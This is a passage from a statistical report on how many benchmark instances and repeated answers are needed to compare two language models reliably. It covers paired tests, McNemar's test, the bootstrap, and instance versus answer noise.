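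The later procedures that Hong and colleagues review have the same form. In Rinott's procedure, the experimenter takes a small first sample from each alternative to estimate its variance S², then increases the sample to h²S²/δ², where the constant h depends on the desired probability of a correct choice. Researchers who compare simulated systems run every system on the same random inputs, which reduces the variance of the difference just as a shared test set does.

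Choosing at random among k alternatives is correct with probability 1/k, so *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) assumes a target probability of correct choice above 1/k. With two models, a random choice is right 50% of the time, so an 80% chance of ranking them correctly is a much weaker guarantee than 80% power in a significance test.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) uses the same threshold of 1.645 standard errors to judge a ranking after scoring. It tests the threshold on two simulated models, with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%, that repeatedly answered the same 30 questions. After 80 answers per question, the better model came first in 83.7% of the simulations. After 199, when the expected gap reached 1.645 standard errors, it came first in 94.7%. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it added answers per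 question, not questions, so the result applies only to those 30 questions.

For a forced choice, such as picking one of two prompts to develop further, 355 instances are enough. Even if the true gap is only 2 points, the better model will rank first about three times in four.

A published claim needs the 1,028 instances, and so does a decision to replace a working system, since switching has its own drawbacks. A significance test on 355 instances would detect the 5-point gap only 38% of the time.

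A researcher who only needs to know whether a new method beats an old one, and doesn't care whether it is worse or merely no better, can use a one-sided test, which needs fewer instances. This test guards against error in one direction only, so 1.645 replaces 1.96 and the running example needs 810 instances. *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (Campelo and Wanner, 2020) recommends the one-sided test for comparisons with a reference algorithm where it makes sense. The researcher has to choose it before seeing the scores.

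### Miller's example and the 1,000-question rule

Miller's advice that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions is widely useful. It is based on a worked example with a gap of 3 points, for which the paper calculates 969 questions. As the previous section noted, the example uses an incorrect variance of 1/9.

Each model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/12. The correlation is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24. The variance of the difference is then

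1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12

and the required number is 7.849 × (1/12)/0.03² ≈ 727. The printed 1/9 would be correct for a correlation of 1/3, because (1/6) × (1 − 1/3) = 1/9.

With the correction, 1,000 questions are more than enough for uniform scores but often too few for right/wrong scores. At 50% accuracy, right/wrong scores have a variance of 1/4, three times that of uniform scores. With the same correlation of 0.5 and the same 3-point gap, they need three times as many questions, about 2,180. With 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 4.4 points. At 90% accuracy, a 3-point gap requires only 785 questions, so 1,000 are enough.

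### Graded scores

The formula for N* also holds for graded scores, but the evaluator has to estimate σ_D from the paired differences, because a graded score's variance does not follow from its average. If a score lies between 0 and 1 and has average p, its variance is at most p(1 − p). Miller points out that the Llama 3 report used p(1 − p) as the variance for fractional scores too, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

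*Autorubric* (2026), for example, compares two research assistants, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, Gemini DeepResearch led by 0.073 with a d of 0.39, which implies a σ_D of about 0.19. When Gemini 3 Flash graded the same systems, the lead was 0.039 with a d of 0.16, and σ_D was about 0.24. The lead was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219).

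With those values of σ_D, detecting a gap of 0.05 would take roughly 110 questions with Sonnet as the judge and 190 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both are far fewer than the 1,028 in the running example, because graded differences are usually small fractions, whereas right/wrong differences are 0 or ±1. The 65 questions are enough to detect gaps of about 0.065 with Sonnet and 0.085 with Gemini 3 Flash. More questions would reduce the noise under either judge, but they would not show which judge grades correctly.

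**The paired t-test.** The formula treats σ_D as known, but the evaluator estimates it from the same instances used for the test. The standard remedy is the paired t-test, which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger cut-off that depends on N, such as 2.09 for 20 instances and 2.00 for 65. Because the cut-off changes with N, Campelo and Wanner search for the smallest N at which the t-test reaches the chosen power.

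Using the t-test instead of the simple formula adds about two instances at α = 5%. For d = 0.5 the requirement rises from 32 instances to 34, and for d = 0.2 it rises from 197 to 199. The difference matters in a study with a few dozen instances but is negligible in one with a thousand.

The t-test and the formula both assume that the average difference follows a normal curve. Wang considers about 100 instances enough for this assumption to hold, but strongly skewed differences can require more. The differences are often less skewed than the scores, because when two models have similar score distributions, large differences in A's favour are about as common as large differences in B's.

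A small pilot can greatly underestimate N* when one model is usually a little better than the other but occasionally much worse. Suppose A beats B by 0.03 on 98% of instances and loses by 0.80 on the other 2%. A's true lead is 0.013, σ_D is 0.116 and N* is about 590. But a pilot of 30 instances has a 55% chance of containing none of A's large losses. The evaluator would then see A ahead by exactly 0.03 on every instance, estimate σ_D as zero and conclude that a handful of instances are enough.

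*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares tests for small evaluations on simulated and real scores. The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test controlled the false-positive rate and had good power. The paper recommends the Wilcoxon test for graded scores, partly because it is slightly more conservative with few instances.

That recommendation has a drawback when models are ranked by their averages. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks in A's favour with those in B's, so it largely ignores how big the biggest differences are. In the example above, it would favour A even if the rare failures were bad enough to put B's average ahead. The t-test is therefore the better default for comparing averages. If the differences follow a normal curve, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more instances than the t-test. Campelo and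 Wanner use such efficiency ratios to convert the required number of instances from one test to the other.

The **paired bootstrap** also avoids assuming a normal curve. It imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the existing data. The evaluator draws N instances at random from the N in the test set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Both models' scores on an instance stay together. The evaluator records the average difference between the models' scores, then repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded averages form a confidence interval, and the gap is significant if the interval excludes zero.

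Keeping the two models' scores on each instance paired is essential. *JevBench* (2026), which tests whether models make consistent decisions on related inputs, scored 21 models on the same cases. A paired bootstrap separated 172 of the 210 pairs of models, while checking for non-overlapping individual confidence intervals separated only 153. Hariri and colleagues recommend declaring a winner only when the intervals do not overlap, but this rule is stricter than necessary for shared instances. If two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the rule requires an observed gap twice as large as the paired test does.

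Wang shows that, for an ordinary average over many instances, the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer as calculating the standard error directly. The bootstrap therefore adds no power, and Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated. Kotawala recommends it for graded scores and found that its false-positive rate was within 0.9 percentage points of 5% on simulated right/wrong scores with 500 instances.

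The basic bootstrap is less reliable with small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the only resampling methods that kept the false-positive rate near or below the intended level were the "smooth" bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resample, and the permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores within each instance. In a simulation with skewed data in *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), intervals from the basic bootstrap and the standard formulas contained the true value too rarely, but those from a corrected bootstrap called BCa contained it close to 95% of the time, even with small samples. The t-test or the permutation test is therefore a better choice with a few dozen graded instances, and the basic bootstrap is adequate with several hundred.

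**Simulation from pilot data.** When the differences are skewed or the planned test is unusual, the evaluator can find the required number by simulation:

1. Run both models on a random pilot sample and record the paired differences.
2. Add the same constant to every difference so that their average equals the gap to detect.
3. Draw N differences with replacement and run the planned test on them.
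4. Repeat step 3 a thousand times. The share of significant results is the power at that N.
5. Increase N until the share reaches 80%.

Step 2 replaces the gap observed in the pilot, which is mostly noise, with the gap the evaluator chose. The method cannot reproduce rare failures that the pilot missed, so the pilot must be large enough to contain some. For well-behaved scores, the method agrees with the formula. On simulated graded scores with a mildly skewed distribution, Kotawala found that the bootstrap reached 80% power at an N within 6% of the one the t-test formula predicted.

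An evaluator can also simulate scores from a fitted distribution. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, studied 4,004 comparisons of machine translation systems at Microsoft, in which people graded translations from 0 to 100. They fitted a distribution in which most scores are high and severe errors are rare, then simulated from it to find the number of judgments that gave the desired power. The simulated requirements were optimistic compared with Microsoft's actual results, so Wei and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

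The usual budget of about 600 judgments per system was also far too small for the actual results. For English to French, the comparisons could detect gaps of 3.8 points or more with 95% power, but the median gap between systems was 1.2 points. The number of judgments needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, not exponentially as Wei and colleagues describe, so detecting a gap of 1.2 points instead of 3.8 would take about ten times as many.

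## Sample sizes for right-or-wrong scores

When every score is right or wrong, the variance of the paired difference depends only on the accuracy gap and how often exactly one of the two models gets an instance right. An evaluator can therefore plan the test by counting these disagreements, without calculating a correlation.

### Discordant instances

Two right/wrong scores can combine in four ways. In the running example (A at 65%, B at 60%, ρ = 0.3), 1,000 instances divide on average like this:

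| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 460 | 190 | 650 |
| A wrong | 140 | 210 | 350 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The models disagree on 190 + 140 = 330 instances, so the discordant share, d, is 0.33. The paired difference D is +1 on the 190 instances that only A gets right, −1 on the 140 that only B gets right, and 0 on the other 670. D² is therefore 1 on every discordant instance and 0 elsewhere, so its average is d. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

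σ_D² = d − δ²

In the running example, the variance is 0.3298 − 0.0025 = 0.3273, the same as from the correlation formula. The two formulas are equivalent because, for fixed accuracies, d decreases linearly as ρ rises (here d = 0.47 − 0.467ρ).

The 670 instances on which the models agree affect the size of the gap between their scores but provide no evidence about which model is better. If the evaluator adds 9,000 easy questions that both models always get right, A's lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.5, but the evidence for the lead is still 190 wins against 140. Adding questions that are too easy or too hard for both models therefore doesn't help rank them.

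### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar of Stanford University published the standard test for this situation in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947). Let b be the number of instances that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. If the models are equally accurate, each discordant instance is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The test checks whether b and c are further apart than coin tosses would usually make them:

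z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Software often reports z² instead, as a chi-square statistic. For the 1,000 instances above, z = 50/√330 = 2.75, so A's lead is significant.

Whether a lead is significant depends on the number of disagreements as well as how they split, as two pairs from Kotawala's leaderboard data show. CalmeRys-78B-Orpo wins 32 of its 52 disagreements with calme-2.4-rys-78b on MMLU-Pro (62%), which is not significant (p = 0.096) because a fair coin tossed 52 times gives a split that uneven fairly often. Reflection-70B wins only 54% of its disagreements with Arcee-Blitz, but there are 3,134 of them, so the evidence of a difference is very strong (p = 0.00005).

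The chance of detecting a gap therefore depends on the share of discordant instances that the better model wins. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, write this share as

p* = 1/2 + δ/(2d)

In the running example, A wins 57.6% of the disagreements. If the models disagreed less often but A's lead were still 5 points, A would win a larger share of them, and the lead would be easier to detect.

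### Connor's sample-size formula

In 1987 R. J. Connor published a formula for the number of pairs that McNemar's test needs. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions*, an online calculator, implements it. In this report's notation it is

N = ( z_{α/2} √d + z_β √(d − δ²) )² / δ²

Connor's formula differs from the general formula because it uses two variances. McNemar's test calculates its cut-off as if the true gap were zero, which makes the variance of D equal to d. The power depends on how much the observed gap varies when the true gap is δ, and that variance is d − δ². The difference is tiny for small gaps. For the running example, Connor's formula gives 1,034 instances and the general formula gives 1,028.

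The table applies Connor's formula to the running example at different correlations.

| ρ | Only A right | Only B right | A's share of disagreements | N for 80% power | Discordant instances expected in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0% | 21.0% | 55% | 1,474 | 693 |
| 0.3 | 19.0% | 14.0% | 58% | 1,034 | 341 |
| 0.6 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 63% | 593 | 112 |
| 0.8 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 76% | 300 | 29 |
| 0.90 (ceiling) | 5.0% | 0% | 100% | 155 | 8 |

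The values in the last column are close to 7.85(d/δ)². It takes about 700 tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 55% of the time from a fair coin, and about 30 if the coin lands heads 76% of the time.

The last row is less trustworthy than the others because a normal curve is a poor approximation with only eight discordant instances. The evaluator should calculate the power exactly instead. *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for the statistics package SAS, describes the method. The number of discordant instances is random, so the program calculates the power for each possible number, multiplies it by the probability of that number, and adds up the results. The general formula gives 150 instances for this row, but the exact version of McNemar's test has only 77% power with 150.

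*Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* (Lachin, 1992) compares several approximations. The SAS manual, citing Lachin, describes Connor's formula as slightly conservative, meaning that it gives a few more pairs than necessary. Miettinen's formula is slightly more accurate but can give too few.

### Updating the estimate of d during the run

As with ρ, a poor guess at d leaves the test too small or larger than necessary. Schepers and colleagues solve this problem for a clinical trial that compares two operations for childhood glaucoma. Partway through the trial, the researchers count the discordant pairs without checking which operation did better in each, then recalculate the sample size.

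This does not raise the false-positive rate. If the two alternatives are equally good, each discordant pair is still a fair coin toss, however many pairs the researchers decide to collect. The early pairs also count towards the final result.

In simulations with a power target of 80%, the method achieved 83–86%. It still performed well when the true discordant share was 17.5% or 30% instead of the planned 20%. Recalculating the sample size too early sometimes makes it much larger than necessary, because the estimate of d is still rough. With d known in advance, a fixed design would have needed 72 patients. The average sample size was 96 when recalculated after 15 patients and 79 when recalculated after 60.

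An evaluator comparing language models can do the same. In the running example, the first 200 instances would contain about 66 disagreements, give or take 7, so the estimate of the required number of instances would fall between roughly 920 and 1,130. The instances must be in random order. The evaluator can safely use the number of disagreements to choose N, but must not look at which model is ahead until the run is complete, because stopping when one model takes the lead would make the comparison unreliable.

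### Four versions of the test

The formula for z relies on a normal curve, and statisticians have proposed several alternatives for small samples:

- The *exact* test calculates the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.
- The *mid-p* test starts from the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split itself.
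- The *continuity-corrected* test subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before dividing by √(b + c). It approximates the exact test.

Versions of McNemar's test can disagree even on large test sets. On HellaSwag's 10,042 instances, Kotawala found 295 that only gemma-7b got right and 249 that only Llama-3-8B got right. The large-sample and mid-p versions give p = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so only the first two results are significant at the 0.05 level.

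*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared four versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The target false-positive rate was 5%. The exact test averaged 2.0% and the corrected test 1.9%, so both were much stricter than intended. The large-sample test averaged 4.3% and exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

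Stricter versions have less power. Kotawala simulated right/wrong scores for 500 instances, with gaps chosen so that the power should be 80%, and ran all the versions on them. The table gives Kotawala's median power alongside the number of pairs that Fagerland and colleagues found necessary for 80% power at a gap of 25 points.

| Version | Median power at N = 500 | Pairs for a 25-point gap | p-value for the HellaSwag pair |
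|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 79% | 42 | 0.049 |
| Mid-p | 79% | 43 | 0.049 |
| Exact | 76% | 49 | 0.054 |
| Continuity-corrected | 76% | 50 | 0.054 |

The 3-point loss is a median. In Kotawala's least favourable setting, the exact and corrected tests missed the 80% target by about 10 points, and the other two tests missed it by 5 to 6.

The stricter tests need more instances. The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c, and making up for that takes about 2/δ more instances. That is 8 more for a 25-point gap, which matches the table, 40 more (about 4%) for the running example, and 200 more for a 1-point gap. The exact test needs nearly the same number.

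A common rule is to use the exact test below 25 discordant instances and the continuity-corrected test at 25 or more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which tests tools for detecting AI-written peer reviews, follows this rule. The rule combines the two strictest versions, so it loses power at every sample size. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting either one. They recommend the mid-p test, or the large-sample test if the false-positive rate can slightly exceed 5%. The mid-p test is the better default for ranking two models because it has almost the same power as the large-sample test and, in those scenarios, kept the false-positive rate below 5%.

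### The smallest number of disagreements that can be significant

The exact test cannot reject at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant instances. If A wins all k discordant instances, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)^k, which is 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six. With six, seven or eight, the result is significant only if the same model wins all of them. With nine or more, it can still be significant if the winner loses one.

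The continuity-corrected test also needs at least six disagreements, all favoring the same model, to find a significant difference. The mid-p test needs five and the large-sample test four. Two equal models that disagree on exactly four instances split them 4–0 one time in eight, so in that case the large-sample test has a false-positive rate of 12.5%. Its overall rate stays near 5% only because it rejects less often at some other numbers of disagreements, and never with three or fewer.

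*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) tested six ways to make AI agents more reliable by resampling or checking their answers. It compared each method with the plain model on 60 school mathematics problems and 60 household tasks in a text-based environment. With 60 tasks, the six-instance minimum equals a lead of 10 percentage points, so no method could show a significant gain with a smaller observed lead.

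Sethi calculates that, on 60 tasks, a method with a true gain of 5 points would win the six tasks needed to detect the gain only 7.9% of the time. A true gain of 10 points would be detected 56% of the time. Detecting a gain with 80% power on 60 tasks would require a true gain of about 13 points, and detecting a 5-point gain with the same power would take 157 tasks.

Sethi's figure of 157 tasks is a best case because it assumes that the new method never fails a task that the plain model solves, as in the ceiling row of the earlier table. If the method instead gained 7.5% of tasks and lost 2.5%, the net gain would still be 5 points, but the general formula would give 306 tasks, and the exact test would need about 40 more. Two different models usually each solve many tasks that the other fails, so 157 tasks would be far too few to compare them.

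Sethi also points out that the number of errors left to fix limits what a test can detect, which a planner can check before running anything. The plain model had already solved 56 of the 60 mathematics problems. A method that only corrects wrong answers could gain at most four, and even a 4–0 result has an exact p-value of 0.125, which is not significant. At the same error rate, 90 problems would contain about six errors, and the method would have to fix all of them to reach significance.

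On the household tasks, one method scored 93.3% against the plain model's 86.7%, winning all four tasks on which their results differed. Sethi's bootstrap interval for this gain, 1.7 to 13.3 points, excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 0.125. The bootstrap interval excludes zero because a resample of the 60 tasks misses all four wins only 1.6% of the time. With so few disagreements, the basic bootstrap is as lenient as the large-sample test, and the exact or mid-p test is safer. Sethi treats the gain as a hypothesis for a larger study, which seems right.

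The same arithmetic applies to *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents refuse unauthorised requests. Each of its three families of attack contains 45 items, so the smallest lead that could be significant in an exact test is 6/45, or 13 points. That was enough for the main result, in which models passed an average of 5.8% of items without information about who was authorised and 49% with it. In one family, giving some models a second kind of information lowered their scores by up to 15.6 points, a net loss of seven items. A net loss of seven would be significant if it came from seven losses and no wins, or from eight losses and one win, but not from nine losses and two wins (p = 0.065).

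If two models agree on every instance, software reports a p-value of 1, but the models may still differ. Sethi shows that with no disagreements on n independent instances, the true discordant share is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. The true gap cannot be larger than the discordant share, so it has the same limit. In one of Sethi's experiments, two methods had identical results on 26 distinct household tasks, which gives a limit of 10.9 points. The limit would be 4.9 points with 60 tasks and 0.3 points with 1,000. It is close to 3/n except on the smallest test sets.

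### A factor-of-two mistake with sample-size calculators

Many planners use a general-purpose calculator for comparing two proportions and then adjust the result for pairing. Kotawala shows that this can halve the calculated sample size.

These calculators often measure the gap by *Cohen's h*, which is the difference between the two proportions after an arcsine transformation. The transformation gives an estimated proportion almost the same variance whatever its value, about 1/n for n instances. For accuracies of 65% and 60%, h = 0.103. Comparing one model's accuracy with a fixed, known value then takes

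(1.96 + 0.84)²/h² ≈ 736 instances

If the two models are scored on separate test sets, both accuracies are uncertain. This doubles the variance of the gap, so each model needs twice as many instances, or 1,471, which is close to the 1,468 that the general formula gives at ρ = 0. Scoring both models on the same instances multiplies the number by 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.3, 1,471 × 0.7 is 1,030, close to the correct 1,028.

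Multiplying 736 by 1 − ρ gives 515 instances, which is too few. The factor 1 − ρ accounts for the part of the two models' noise that cancels, but 736 includes the noise of only one model. A test on 515 instances has 51% power instead of 80%.

Kotawala proves that for small gaps the shortcut always gives about half the required number of instances. Across the 40 Open LLM Leaderboard pairs, the shortcut's number was 0.49 to 0.56 times the required one. The error is harmless when the test set is much larger than either number, but it matters for close competitors, where 515 instances may seem like enough when 1,028 are needed.

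According to Kotawala, Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R function `pwr.2p.test` all return 736 instances for each model, while the Python package statsmodels returns 1,471. The claim about R looks wrong, because `pwr.2p.test` is a two-group function that includes the factor of two and returns 1,471. The package's one-proportion function, `pwr.p.test`, returns 736. No correct two-group calculation could give 736, because two separate test sets of that size have only 51% power. The mistake therefore more likely comes from using a one-proportion routine, or copying its formula, and treating the answer as the size of each group.

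A planner can check any tool by entering 65% and 60% as two independent groups, with α = 5% and 80% power:

| Output | What it counts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| About 736 | One model against a fixed value | Double it, then multiply by 1 − ρ |
| About 1,470 | Each of two separate groups | Multiply by 1 − ρ |
| About 2,940 | Both groups together | Halve it, then multiply by 1 − ρ |

A routine for McNemar's test is safer because it needs no adjustment. Zarathu's calculator takes the share of instances that only A gets right and the share that only B gets right. G\*Power's paired routine takes the sum of those shares, called the discordant share, and the odds ratio, which is A's share divided by B's. *Paired Samples Proportions*, part of the documentation for the power calculator PAMLj, gives a test case in which shares of 0.32 and 0.08, 90% power and α = 5% should yield 69 pairs. For the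 running example, a discordant share of 0.33 and an odds ratio of 1.357 should yield about 1,034 pairs, or about 40 more if the tool assumes the exact test.

### Miller's formula and the 2.15-fold saving

Kotawala presents the median 2.15-fold saving from pairing, which ranged from 1.33 to 5.39, as a saving over Miller's formula. But that formula already includes the covariance between the two models' scores:

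n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where x_A and x_B are the average scores the two models would get on a question if they answered it many times. The σ² terms are the random variation between a model's answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question. Pairing helps when the covariance is positive, because this makes ω² smaller.

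If each model answers once, the bracketed term in Miller's formula equals σ_D², because the random variation in A's answers is independent of the variation in B's and adds nothing to the covariance. The formula then gives 1,028 instances for the running example, the same as Kotawala's.

The 2.15-fold saving in instances is relative to a calculation that sets the covariance to zero, as if each model had its own test set. If a sample size from Miller's formula already accounts for the covariance, dividing it by 2.15 would count the benefit of pairing twice and leave the test with less than half the instances it needs.

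## Repeated answers and related instances

The formula for N* counts independent instances, but an evaluation often produces many more scores than independent instances. If two models answer 100 questions ten times each, each model has 1,000 scores, but the evaluator has sampled only 100 questions. Similarly, ten questions about one newspaper article provide less information than ten questions about ten articles. In both cases, the evaluator can calculate how much less information the scores provide than the same number of scores from independent instances.

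### Instance noise and answer noise

Suppose a model solves a certain programming task 70% of the time. Its expected score on that task is 0.7, and any single score of 1 or 0 is the expected score plus a random deviation. Write x_A for A's expected score on an instance and ε_A for the deviation of one answer, and likewise for B. The paired difference is then

D = (x_A − x_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

The part x_A − x_B changes only from one instance to the next. Its variance across instances, ω², is the *instance noise* in the comparison. The part ε_A − ε_B changes every time the models answer. Because the two models answer independently, their variances add, and the sum σ_A² + σ_B² (averaged over instances) is the *answer noise*. The deviations average zero on every instance, so they are uncorrelated with x_A − x_B, and

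σ_D² = ω² + σ_A² + σ_B²

Now let A answer every instance K_A times and B K_B times, and let the evaluator average each model's answers. The average of K independent deviations has 1/K of the variance of one, so the answer noise shrinks. The instance noise stays the same, because all the answers are to the same instance. This is why Miller's formula, given in the previous section, divides each model's answer noise by its number of answers:

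N = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

K_A and K_B can differ. A model that always gives the same answer, for example, needs to answer only once.

Suppose half of each model's variance in the running example (A at 65%, B at 60%, ρ = 0.3) is answer noise. Then σ_A² is 0.114, σ_B² is 0.120 and ω² is 0.094. The table shows how many instances are needed to detect the 5-point gap with 80% power.

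| Answers per instance from each model | Variance of D | Instances needed | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.327 | 1,028 | 1,028 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 661 | 1,322 |
| 5 | 0.140 | 441 | 2,205 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 368 | 3,680 |
| Unlimited | 0.094 | 294 | – |

Ten answers per instance cut the number of instances by almost two-thirds but more than triple the total number of answers. No number of answers per instance reduces the requirement below 294 instances.

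A model's average over several answers to the same instance is a graded score, so the evaluator should run the paired t-test on these averages. Running McNemar's test on all the answers at once would treat ten answers to one instance as ten instances.

Miller illustrates the effect of K with 198 questions whose expected scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5 between the models, with answer noise of 1/6 per model. Miller reports that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, but this calculation also uses the incorrect ω² of 1/9. With the correct value of 1/12, the gap falls from 12.9 points to 6.8, so averaging helps slightly more than reported. Unlimited answers would lower it to 5.7.

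On some tests, an evaluator can remove answer noise without repeating any questions. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score. Miller recommends this wherever the model doesn't have to reason in writing before it answers.

### How answer noise limits the correlation

Because answer noise adds to each model's variance but not to the covariance, the correlation between single-answer scores is lower than the correlation r between the models' expected scores:

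ρ = r √(R_A R_B)

Here R is the share of a model's variance that comes from the instances. Since r is at most 1, ρ cannot exceed √(R_A R_B).

Under the Beta distribution that Wang fitted to the expected scores, instance and answer noise each contribute p(1 − p)/2 to the variance of a model's score. R is then one half, so ρ cannot exceed 0.5, which is also the correlation between two runs of the same model. In the running example, the accuracies alone would allow a ρ of up to 0.90. At ρ = 0.5 the example needs about 735 instances, and no pair of models with this much answer noise could need fewer without repeating answers.

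The limit is higher for models whose answers vary less from run to run. The correlation between two runs of one model estimates R directly, and in Chen's data it was 0.80. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. Their estimates of R had a median of 0.74 and ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, so scores from those two models could not correlate above about 0.75. Kotawala found a correlation of 0.99 between two variants of one model, which is possible only with almost no answer noise, as when a benchmark scores each model's most probable option instead of a sampled answer.

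Averaging answers raises the limit. With K answers per instance, R becomes KR/(1 + (K − 1)R), so five answers raise it from 0.5 to 0.83. In the running example, r is 0.6, and the correlation ρ between the models' scores rises from 0.3 with one answer to 0.5 with five. A ρ from a single-answer pilot is therefore too low for planning a comparison with averaged answers. Using a ρ from averaged scores to plan a single-answer test is a worse error, because it makes the test too small.

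### How large the two kinds of noise are

Wang measured the standard error due to instances and the standard error due to answers for many pairs of models. On MATH500, where the models had answered each question about 1,000 times, the first was typically less than half of the second. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth for two models trained further from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training). The instance variance was therefore typically less than a quarter of the answer variance on MATH500, and about 1/36 of it for the pair on SWE-bench Verified.

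Averaging has a large effect when answer noise dominates this strongly. In the SWE-bench comparison, one model led the other by 1.7 standard errors with a single answer per task, which is not statistically significant. After Wang averaged the scores of five consecutive training checkpoints, the lead was 3.5 standard errors. The formula gives about 3.6 for a variance ratio of 1/36 and an unchanged gap. However, the five checkpoints are slightly different models, so the result applies to a stretch of training rather than to any one model.

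Wang also estimated the smallest significant lead on HumanEval's 164 problems for a typical pair of models that solve about half of them:

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

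Pairing or averaging alone reduces the required lead to about three quarters of its original size, but together they reduce it to between a fifth and a third. Pairing removes the effect of difficulty that the models share, and most of the remaining variation is answer noise, which averaging reduces.

Zhou and colleagues found much smaller benefits. On their 99 problems, unlimited repetition would narrow a confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, which left little answer noise to average away. But those intervals are for single models' scores, which still include the noise from difficulty that models share. GPT-4.1 had an instance variance of 0.188 and an answer variance of 0.055, so repetition could narrow its interval by only 12%. For the gap between two such models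 whose expected scores correlate at 0.8, ω² would be 0.075 and the answer variance 0.109, so repetition could narrow the interval by 36%.

The balance between answer noise and instance noise also depends on *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, Wang found that answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and instance noise at 0.2, though total noise was similar at both. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, which is probably another reason they found so little answer noise.

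Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove answer noise. On a true/false test where a model's expected scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the instance variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every expected score becomes 0 or 1. The instance variance rises to 1/4, the previous total of the two variances, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. If the expected scores were instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, temperature zero would raise the model's accuracy from 67% to 75%. Evaluators should therefore test models at the temperature people will use.

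Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 combinations of model, temperature and agent software ten times on SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature zero did not consistently narrow the range. In one case at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's two attempts to fix the same issue in the Django web framework began with the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged. One put the new code in the wrong place and failed, and the other succeeded.

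### Estimating the two parts

An evaluator needs at least two answers per instance from each model to separate instance noise from answer noise. The answer noise is the average variance of a model's scores within an instance, dividing by K − 1 instead of K. The instance noise is the variance of the averaged differences across instances, minus the answer noise that averaging left behind:

ω² = Var(average A − average B) − (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K

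The subtraction matters because ω² is often small compared with the answer noise. In Wang's test on MATH500, with five answers per question, the estimate of ω² was off by about 70% without the subtraction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because every question contributes the same bias.

Estimating answer noise from the variation in total scores between runs is unbiased but very imprecise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of the estimate from individual questions. The question-level estimate assumes that randomness is independent across questions, which holds for separately sampled answers but not for models trained from different random seeds.

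Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. Their estimates of how much repetition could help were rough even with three runs, so a pilot can show whether answer noise dominates but can't measure its exact share.

### More instances or more answers

If instances are free and the budget is a fixed number of answers per model, M, the evaluator can afford N = M/K instances. The variance of the observed gap is then

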